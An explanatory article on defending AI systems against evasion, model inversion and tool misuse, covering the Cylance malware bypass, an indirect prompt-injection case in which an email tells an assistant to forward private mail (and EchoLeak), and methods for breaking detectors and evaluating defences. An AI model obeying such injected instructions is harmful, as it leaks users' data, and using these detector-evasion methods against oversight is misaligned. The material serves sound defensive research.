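# Defending AI Systems Against Evasion, Model Inversion and Tool Misuse

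## The three attacks and the two kinds of defence

Evasion, model inversion and tool misuse are attacks that exploit how an artificial intelligence model turns inputs into outputs and what it learned in training, so there is often no single faulty line of code to correct. Most other computer intrusions depend on a mistake in a program, such as a missing password check, and stop working once someone corrects it.

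In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. In model inversion, someone reconstructs training data, or features of the people in it, from a model or its outputs. In tool misuse, an agent, meaning a language model that acts through software, uses a tool it is allowed to use, such as an email account, for a purpose that its user or operator did not authorise.

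Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used taxonomy of the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy contrasts the field with modern cryptography, where designers can often prove a method secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

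### A case of each

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. The researchers had noticed that the product was strongly biased towards one video game. They copied text strings from the game's main program file and added them to the end of malicious files, without changing the malicious code. CylancePROTECT scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). The trade outlet SC Media reported that the score for a malicious version of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, rose from −852 to +999.

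Estimates of how often this worked differ. In its own summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Skylight claims success with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a CERT Coordination Center advisory for users of the product, gives about 85% as the reported rate and 50% as Cylance's figure from internal tests. At either rate, the attacker gains a lot for little effort, because old malware becomes usable again without being rewritten.

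In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct information about its training data. Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on photographs of its staff, with one output per employee, and lets outsiders submit a picture and read the scores. An attacker who has an employee's name but no photograph can start from a blank image, make small changes, and keep those that raise that employee's score, repeating this until the picture resembles the person. Vassilev and colleagues credit Fredrikson and colleagues with introducing model inversion, and note that the result represents the class and resembles the training pictures in content but does not directly reproduce any of them. A resemblance may be enough for an attacker who only wants to know what the employee looks like.

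In the email case, the attacker needs no direct contact with the model. An assistant built into an email program reads an incoming message containing text that tells it to forward certain emails to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker gets the victim's private correspondence without logging in. This technique, called indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in content that an agent reads while working. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that sent data out in an image URL. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

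### What goes on inside the model

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It receives the input *x* as a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel or a set of measurements describing a program file. Layers of arithmetic turn that list into another one, the features *f(x)*. In a typical neural network the last layer then computes one score per class:

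*z = W f(x) + b*

Here *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of offsets, both fixed during training. A further step usually rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users read as the model's confidence in each class:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

The classifier picks the class with the highest score, whether or not the features that raised the score are good reasons for that choice. In the Cylance case, the game's strings pushed the file towards "benign", and the malicious code in the same file did not outweigh them.

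Someone who has the weights can also calculate how a score would respond to a small change in each input number. This list of responses is called the gradient, and two of the three attacks use it. In evasion, the attacker starts from a real input and follows the gradient away from the correct class. In the face attack, the attacker starts from an empty image and follows the gradient towards a chosen person. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the scores the model returns.

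Training sets the weights by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error as a single number (the loss), and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Theweights do not store the photographs as files, but they do keep traces of them. For example, a model's loss tends to be lower on examples from its training set than on new ones. Memorisation can go much further. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which neural networks memorised randomly selected datasets, and a result by Feldman that a model must memorise training labels to come close to the lowest possible error on new data. If Feldman is right, careful engineering will not remove all leakage from a model that learns well.

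Language models need a different explanation. Such a model takes in text and produces more text, and on its own it cannot send an email. What makes it an agent is a program around it, which works in a loop:

1. The program gives the model the user's request along with a description of each available tool and the fields that the tool requires.
2. The model writes a structured request, for example the name of the email tool with a recipient and a message filled in. This is a tool call.
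3. The program reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

Ordinary code runs between the second and third steps and controls whether the third step happens. A defender can add checks to this code that work no matter what the model writes.

This loop is vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can mark which text comes from whom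 and train the model to give some of it more authority, but the model has to learn that distinction and can get it wrong.

### Where the attacks sit in NIST's taxonomy

The taxonomy divides systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. It lists evasion under predictive AI as an integrity violation, meaning that the attacker makes the system produce a wrong result of the attacker's choosing. It lists model inversion under data reconstruction, which is a type of privacy attack. NIST uses "model inversion" narrowly, for recovering a representative of a class, as in the face case. The wider usage suits a defender better because it covers any reconstruction of training data or of features of the people in it.

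Vassilev and colleagues give tool misuse no entry of its own. They cover it partly under indirect prompt injection and partly in a short section on the security of agents, where they described research as still in its early stages in March 2025. Tool misuse can also happen without an attacker. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a call for comments from early 2026, lists adversarial data and poisoned models among the risks of agents, and separately lists the risk that a model takes harmful actions when nobody has tampered with its inputs.

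Three related attacks are easy to confuse with these. Poisoning corrupts a model during training by altering its data or weights, whereas evasion changes only the model's input. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training set, but does not recover the record's contents. Revealing membership can itself be damaging, for example if the set is a study of patients with a rare disease. Model extraction copies the model rather than its training data, often to make another attack easier.

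NIST gives each class an identifier for use in other documents: NISTAML.022 for evasion, NISTAML.032 for reconstruction and NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. Anyone copying these into a risk register should check them against the body of the text. Since June 2025, the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of identifiers begins.

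### What a threat model has to state

A threat model uses five facts to describe what the attacker wants and can do. Without a threat model, a claim that a defence works has no definite meaning.

The attacker's *goal* may be to get any wrong answer or a particular one, which is usually harder. It may also be to obtain information or to make an agent take an action.

*Access* is what the attacker can control or use. In evasion, the attacker controls the input. In the face attack, the attacker can send queries. In the email attack, the attacker controls some content that the agent will later read, which NIST calls resource control.

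Attackers differ in their *knowledge* of the system. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and, under NIST's definition, also its training data and design. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, which may include confidence scores or just the winning label. Many real situations lie in between and are called gray-box. Researchers test against white-box attackers mainly to cover the worst case, including adaptive attacks, which someone who knows the defence has tuned to defeat it. Criminals often manage with much less knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study Vassilev and colleagues summarise, examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used gradients.

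A large *number of tries* can make an unreliable attack likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works once in a hundred times therefore has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. In black-box evasion, the attacker also needs repeated tries to learn from the model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

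Finally, there are *limits on what the attacker can alter*. A changed malware file must still run. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation bound, *r*, which is the largest change to an input that they test a defence against.

| | Altered malware file | Reconstructed face | Email to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A "benign" verdict on a malicious file | A recognisable picture of a named person | Private files sent to the attacker |
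| Access | The file, and a copy of the antivirus product | Queries to the model, or its weights | An email that the assistant will read |
| Knowledge | Which features the product relies on | The person's name or label | That the victim uses an assistant, and roughly which tools it has |
| Number of tries | Practically unlimited on the attacker's own copy | As many queries as the service allows; no limit with the weights | One per email, plus rehearsals on an account of the attacker's own |
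| Limits on alteration | The file must still run and do its work | Almost none, as any image is a valid query | Only the content of the email, which must get through mail filters |

Whether a defence is worth having can depend on the attacker's access to the model. Hiding the confidence scores makes the model inversion attack on faces harder for someone who can only send queries, but does not hinder someone who has the weights.

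### Active defence and hardening

The defender builds hardening into the model or system beforehand, and it works the same whether or not anyone notices an attack. An active defence acts on an attack in progress by detecting, blocking or containing it, or by misleading the attacker. The two differ in whether the system changes its behaviour once it registers signs of an attack. A fixed rule that an assistant may send mail only within the company is hardening, even though it stops attacks, because it applies to every message. A monitor that suspends the assistant after an unusual request is an active defence.

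Feature squeezing can be used for either hardening or active defence. The technique, which Brink, van Stijn and colleagues survey in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, reduces the colour depth of an image and smooths differences between pixels, which leaves an attacker less room for small alterations. Applying it to every image before classification is hardening. A defender can also use it actively, by running the model on both the original and the squeezed image and treating a disagreement between the two results as a sign of tampering.

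Papers use the word "active" differently, so a paper's own label is a poor guide to the kind of defence it describes. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which deals with model extraction, calls a defence active only if it perturbs the model's outputs or makes queries more costly. It classes detecting suspicious queries as passive, which is close to the reverse of the definition above. Brink and colleagues avoid the word and sort defences by the phase of a model's life in which they apply, from data preparation through training to operation. Defences in the operating phase can still be of either kind. A monitor that shuts the model down when its loss deviates from the expected values is active, while a set of models that vote on every answer is hardening.

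Working systems combine both kinds of defence. Cylance's patch removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, which is hardening, and added controls to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score, which is active defence. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center disagreed. It expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still fool the model through the remaining features, because the model resembled neural networks that researchers had fooled in other fields. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes the attack harder. It advised adding layers that do not depend on the model, such as conventional signatures and a second check at the mail server or web proxy.

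The formula for repeated tries gives a rough estimate of how much hardening and monitoring help when combined. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500. Hardening that cuts the success rate to one in a thousand lowers that chance to 39%. A monitor that leaves the rate unchanged but locks the attacker out after 20 attempts lowers it to 18%. Using both lowers it to 2%. These figures are invented, and they overstate the protection because real attackers learn from their failures and can come back under another account.

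## Testing whether a defence works

Any estimate of how well a defence works depends on an attack success rate, which testers measure by attacking the system. This is harder than measuring clean accuracy, where a tester runs a few thousand unaltered inputs through the model and counts the errors. Robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the bound *r*, and nobody can try them all. When an attack fails, the model may have resisted it, or the attack may have been too weak to find an adversarial example that exists. Both cases produce the same result, so a weak attack can make a defence seem more effective than it is.

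### The procedure

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a guide to testing at a time when most newly published defences quickly failed. Their advice, which they warn against following mechanically, comes down to six steps:

1. Fix the threat model.
2. Measure the undefended system, on ordinary inputs and under attack.
3. Run standard attacks against the defended system.
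4. Design an attack against this particular defence.
5. Check that the attack itself was not simply failing.
6. Report what the defence costs in ordinary use.

The same steps apply to model inversion and tool misuse, but with a different measure of success. For tool misuse, this could be the share of attempts in which an agent makes a tool call its user did not authorise.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if it is easy to replace after a leak and queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet these conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can compare the outputs with the expected ones and subtract the difference. The threat model should rarely limit how many steps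 of a calculation the attacker can run, since Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Measuring the undefended system as well shows how much the defence adds. It also checks that the attack works, since an attack that fails without the defence can't be used to test it.

The usual standard attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from a real input *x* with correct class *y* and repeats one small move:

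*xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))*

*L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its gradient with respect to the input, and *α* is the step size. Each step changes every input number slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is further than *r* from *x*, *Proj* moves it back to the bound. Because any one method can fail for accidental reasons, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding attacks of other types. In a transfer attack, for example, the tester builds adversarial examples on a similar model and tries them on the defended one.

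### Why the attack has to fit the defence

Standard attacks take little effort to run and rule out weak defences. However, their designers tuned them against older defences, so withstanding them is poor evidence that a new defence works. From 2017 to 2020, evasion defences that had withstood standard attacks often failed against attacks tailored to them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Two used neural networks trained to tell altered images of handwritten digits from ordinary ones. These two caught about 98% of adversarial examples when the attacker didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector as if they were one network. They got past both detectors every time, with alterations only about 10% larger than before.

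Their attack on another detector shows how easily a tester can stop too early. This detector runs each input through the model many times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and flags inputs whose results vary. It still caught 60% of the examples from the first tailored attack. Carlini and Wagner found that the quantity their attack was minimising behaved too erratically for gradient descent. They replaced it with an average over many fixed versions of the network, and the success rate rose to 98%. Even so, they call this the only one of the ten detectors that they did not completely break. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, although people still could not see them.

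A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine learning conference ICLR, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, with an attack success rate of 45%. The other two defences, whose claims held up, used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

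Almost no one tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, and by 2020 nearly everyone did. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. In many cases, the original testers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

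One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise to an input and checks how far the scores shift. Its designers assumed that noise would disturb an adversarial example more than an ordinary picture, and reported catching 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce examples with either unusually high confidence or unusually little resistance to noise. They instead picked an ordinary picture from another class and altered the input until its scores matched that picture's. The detector caught 17% or 10% of these attacks, depending on its settings. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

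Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to work out what each defence depends on.

Tramèr and colleagues selected their thirteen cases to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen defences failed doesn't show how often defences fail in general. The 2018 study is a better guide because it covered every defence of its type at one conference. Based on its results, a reader in 2018 should have expected about three in four such claims to fail.

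### Gradient masking

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. This defeats attacks that follow the gradient, so the defence gets excellent results when tested only against those attacks.

Athalye and colleagues describe several causes. A defence may contain a step whose output jumps, such as rounding, where the gradient is zero or does not exist. It may use randomness, so that a gradient calculated for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large.

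Attackers can often work around these obstacles. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function *g* that changes it only a little, so that *g(x) ≈ x*, and then runs the classifier *f*. If *g* has no usable gradient, the attacker runs the whole system forwards but leaves *g* out when calculating the gradient. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough over many steps. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

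One of the thirteen defences from 2020, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the loss changes in sudden jumps. The gradient at one point gives no information about the loss beyond the nearest jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around each input to find the overall slope of the loss. The defence's designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy for the version that also used adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

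Some results are impossible for an attack that works properly. Athalye and colleagues list the following as signs of masking:

| Result | Why it suggests that the attack is failing |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| A single large step beats many small ones | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| Random search within *r* finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | A directed search should find them first |
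| Success does not rise when *r* grows | The larger bound allows every alteration that the smaller one did |
| Success stays below 100% with no bound at all | The attacker could replace the input with one from another class |

Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, showed the first sign in its designers' own results. They reported 80% robust accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples carried over from another model. A better white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced robust accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding reached roughly 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

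A defence can show none of these signs and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning in the paper on the noise-based detector, but they defeated the detector completely. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct check, which is to plant an adversarial example and test whether the attack can find it.

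The tester keeps the defended model up to its features *f(x)* and replaces only the last layer. The tester then draws random points around one unaltered input, some well inside the bound *r* and others exactly on it, and trains the new layer to separate the two groups without error. The sampled points on the bound are now adversarial examples, and a working attack should find one. A random search on the same model shows how difficult the task is. For detectors, the tester runs the check twice, first with the attack set to avoid the detector and then with it set to trigger the detector. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass the first round but should fail the second.

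Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An evaluation that fails the check gives no reason to believe the defence is strong, but the failure does not prove that the defence is weak.

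### False alarms and repeated tries

A defence can also make a system perform worse when nobody is attacking it. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared large groups of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 94% for undefended models and 88% for defended ones. The groups contain different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the defences reduce accuracy. Some defences are also slow. In one configuration, the noise-based detector had to run the model on thousands of noisy copies of every input.

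For a detector, the main cost is usually false alarms, and their effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 query in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary queries. A million queries then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary queries. The probability that an alarm is real is

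*99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098*

or about one in a hundred. If the system blocks whatever the detector flags, it turns away about a hundred legitimate queries for each attack it stops. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change this. To make half the alarms real, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

A low success rate per attempt can also mislead. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and about a 99% chance in a hundred. A claim that the defence stops 95% of attacks is therefore correct only for single attempts.

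Tramèr and colleagues found a similar real case, in which a classifier that used random sampling misclassified the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore resubmit the image until the model made a mistake. Each run used fresh random numbers, so it is reasonable to treat the runs as independent. Averaging over more samples fixes the problem but makes every answer slower. A model without randomness would give the same answer each time, so the attacker would have to vary the input.

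### Reading a defence report

A report on a defence should give at least these figures:

- the bound *r* and how it measures a change, along with what the attacker knows and can do;
- clean accuracy with and without the defence;
- robust accuracy with and without the defence, under the strongest adaptive attack and at several values of *r*;
- for a detector, the share of attacks it catches at a stated false-alarm rate;
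- the attack success rate after as many tries as the threat model allows;
- the settings of each attack, with evidence that doubling the number of steps does not raise its success.

An average over several attacks can hide a complete failure. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Average robust accuracy is 50%, yet an attacker who can use both methods succeeds on every image. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for results per example, counting an input as safe only if every attack on it fails. Averages over different types of alteration have the same weakness. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading image models. The figure comes from a single independent researcher and needs confirmation.

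Detector papers often give the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. But the AUC covers all false-alarm rates, including many that no operator could accept. A detector that catches no attacks at false-alarm rates below 1% and every attack at 1% or above has an AUC of 0.99. If 1 query in 10,000 is an attack, the operator of that detector must either catch no attacks or accept about 100 false alarms for every real one.

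Plain accuracy is an even worse measure, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time on the same traffic. Carlini and Wagner recommend that papers report, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. This allows comparison between papers, but anyone running a busy service needs to know the share caught at a much lower false-alarm rate.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, which the RobustBench leaderboard uses to rank models, gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a real attacker may do much better. The result is most informative for defences similar to those the attacks were developed against. An evaluation of an unusual defence is incomplete unless it includes an attempt to break that particular design.

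### Real attackers and the worst case

Fenaux and colleagues object that these tests assume an attacker who is rare in practice. They consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because companies keep their weights secret, and they think query limits can largely counter black-box attacks. They regard transfer attacks as the realistic threat, since the attacker develops the attack on another model and contacts the target only to deliver it. In trials with nine attacks and 181 models, attackers did better when their own model and the target were both defended or both undefended. They conclude that a defender can benefit from concealing whether a defence is in place.

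Their data also show that the usual transfer tests, which use adversarial examples built on undefended models, can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73.

Evidence from commercial systems weakens the objection further. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using a basic gradient attack on publicly available image models. They then submitted the pictures to commercial models that answer questions about images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose weights and design they did not know. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify a person or miss content that a filter should block, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The researchers consider these rates lower bounds, because a real attacker could test pictures privately and use only the ones that worked.

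Secret weights still give some protection, and a defender who can keep them secret may reasonably test against an attacker who lacks them. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model needs a different test from a self-driving car. But they reject any threat model in which the attacker does not know the defence, even for black-box attacks. On this point their argument is stronger than that of Fenaux and colleagues, because a company can replace a leaked key in minutes but would have to build another defence to regain the advantage once outsiders learn how its model is defended.

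Tests within a small bound *r* can also understate what real attackers can do. Skylight's altered malware files and the cropped phishing images that Apruzzese and colleagues found would both exceed such a bound. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that small-change bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum requirement. A model that fails against tiny alterations will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will withstand one. A test of a malware scanner should therefore allow any change that leaves the malware working.

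## Hardening classifiers against altered inputs

A classifier combines thousands of input numbers, so an attacker who shifts all of them slightly in a harmful direction can change the answer with alterations too small to see. Adversarial training prepares a model for such alterations by including them in its training. Randomised smoothing and formal verification try to prove that no alteration within a stated bound will change the answer.

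### Why small changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a classifier with one layer and two classes. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results into a score *z*. The probability it gives to the correct class is then

*1 / (1 + exp(−z))*

Suppose a picture consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. The score is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. An attacker changes each number by 0.01, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so all 10,000 changes lower it by 5, from 2 to −3, and the probability drops to 5%.

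Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore handle grainy pictures well and still fail against an attacker who makes smaller changes. The attacker's advantage over random changes also grows with the number of inputs, so large pictures are no safer than small ones.

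A neural network is not linear, but close to any one input it behaves roughly as if it were, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that relies on this:

*x′ = x + r · sign(∇L(x, y))*

The attacker changes every input number by the full bound *r*, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear score if the bound applies to each number separately. Researchers call this per-pixel bound ℓ∞. The main alternative is the Euclidean bound, ℓ2, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

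One large step can fail to find an altered input that fools the classifier, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in robustness tests, therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. With a per-pixel bound, its projection step moves any value outside the range from *x* − *r* to *x* + *r* to the nearest end of that range. Testers often repeat the search from several random points within the bound.

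The number of attack steps affects measured robust accuracy. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked a small hardened network on CIFAR-10 with *r* = 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy was 56.96% against the one-step attack, 49.12% against 20 steps of PGD and 47.51% against 100. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, reduced it to 44.28%. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the model's robust accuracy by more than 12 percentage points.

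### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective:

*min(θ) E [ max(‖δ‖ ≤ r) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]*

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *δ* for the alteration, and *E* for the average over the training data. The inner part looks for the alteration that hurts the model most. The outer part looks for the weights that keep this worst loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two:

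1. Take a batch of training examples with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each example to find an altered version with a high loss.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered versions, still using the correct labels.
4. Shift the weights slightly to lower that loss, then start again with the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch, because alterations that fooled the model before a weight update may not fool it afterward. The attack also only approximately maximizes the loss. If it is too weak, or if the model learns to mask its gradients, the training loss falls without a matching gain in robustness.

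The developer first has to choose the bound, *r*. A larger *r* covers a stronger attacker but usually reduces clean accuracy more, and at some point the altered picture no longer matches its label. The usual per-pixel bounds are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. According to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), researchers set these bounds so that the correct label should stay the same.

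The number of attack steps largely determines how much compute training takes. Gonçalves and colleagues used ten steps, so each weight update took about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times the compute of ordinary training. They reduced the compute by splitting training into a long first stage with small pictures and a one-step attack, and a short second stage with full-size pictures and a three-step attack. Using more steps in the first stage did not improve robust accuracy. In the second stage, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

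Model size and the amount of training data have larger effects. The RobustBench leaderboard lists several models that differ mainly in either size or data, all tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second, if present, is the width.

| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
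| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Across the first three rows, only the network grows, which adds 7.6 points of robust accuracy. From the fourth row to the fifth, the network stays the same and the extra images add 8.7 points. In the last row, half as many synthetic images from a better generator gave a higher result, so the quality of synthetic images can matter more than their number. Extra data also raise clean accuracy, so a developer who can obtain or generate more images should usually do so before trying more elaborate methods.

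### What the leaderboard shows

RobustBench bases its ranking on AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third searches for the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the model's outputs. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed on, so a picture counts as safe only if all four fail.

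In April 2026, the top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is a still larger network, trained with 300 million synthetic images. An undefended network on the same leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The first model trained with PGD in this way, from 2018, has 44.04% robust accuracy, about 30 points below the top model. Even so, an attacker can make the top model misclassify about one in five test pictures, in addition to the 6% it gets wrong without any attack.

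ImageNet is harder, even with half the bound. The most robust ImageNet model that Croce and colleagues distribute has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. These rankings are also somewhat dated, since the newest RobustBench entry is from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

AutoAttack can miss attacks that work, so the board also records the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. The difference can change the ranking. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained model's features, appeared to raise the top CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the add-on reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the model without it. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but such an attack reduced it to 68.94%. A defender choosing a model from the board should therefore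 compare the lowest accuracies found.

Smaller gains warrant the same caution. An add-on proposed by Gonçalves and colleagues, which rescales a network's internal signals, raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. In the same comparison, an older add-on called CAS raised robust accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

RobustBench normally excludes models that use randomness, have zero gradients or run a search for each answer, because no fixed set of attacks tests them reliably. Such a model's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence for or against its quality, but its designers need to provide an adaptive evaluation or a proof of robustness.

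### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on hardened models often report clean accuracy without giving the figure for a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. At the per-pixel bounds given above, the clean accuracy of hardened models was on average 7.59 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points lower on ImageNet than that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, the gap was 17.47 points.

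On CIFAR-10, this means errors on unaltered pictures rise from about 5 in 100 to more than 12. For a service that rarely faces attacks, those extra errors could do more harm than the attacks.

The averages include many older models, and the loss has since shrunk. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of hardened models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. For about half of the models, Bunzel could not find a published figure for the exact design and used one for a similar design. With exact matches only, the average loss was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet average uses only exact matches.

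The size of the loss depends heavily on the baseline. Against the best ordinary model of any design, the mean loss on ImageNet was 17.88 points. This figure is relevant to a company that can use any model, while the figure for matched designs is relevant to one that has already chosen a network and is deciding whether to harden it.

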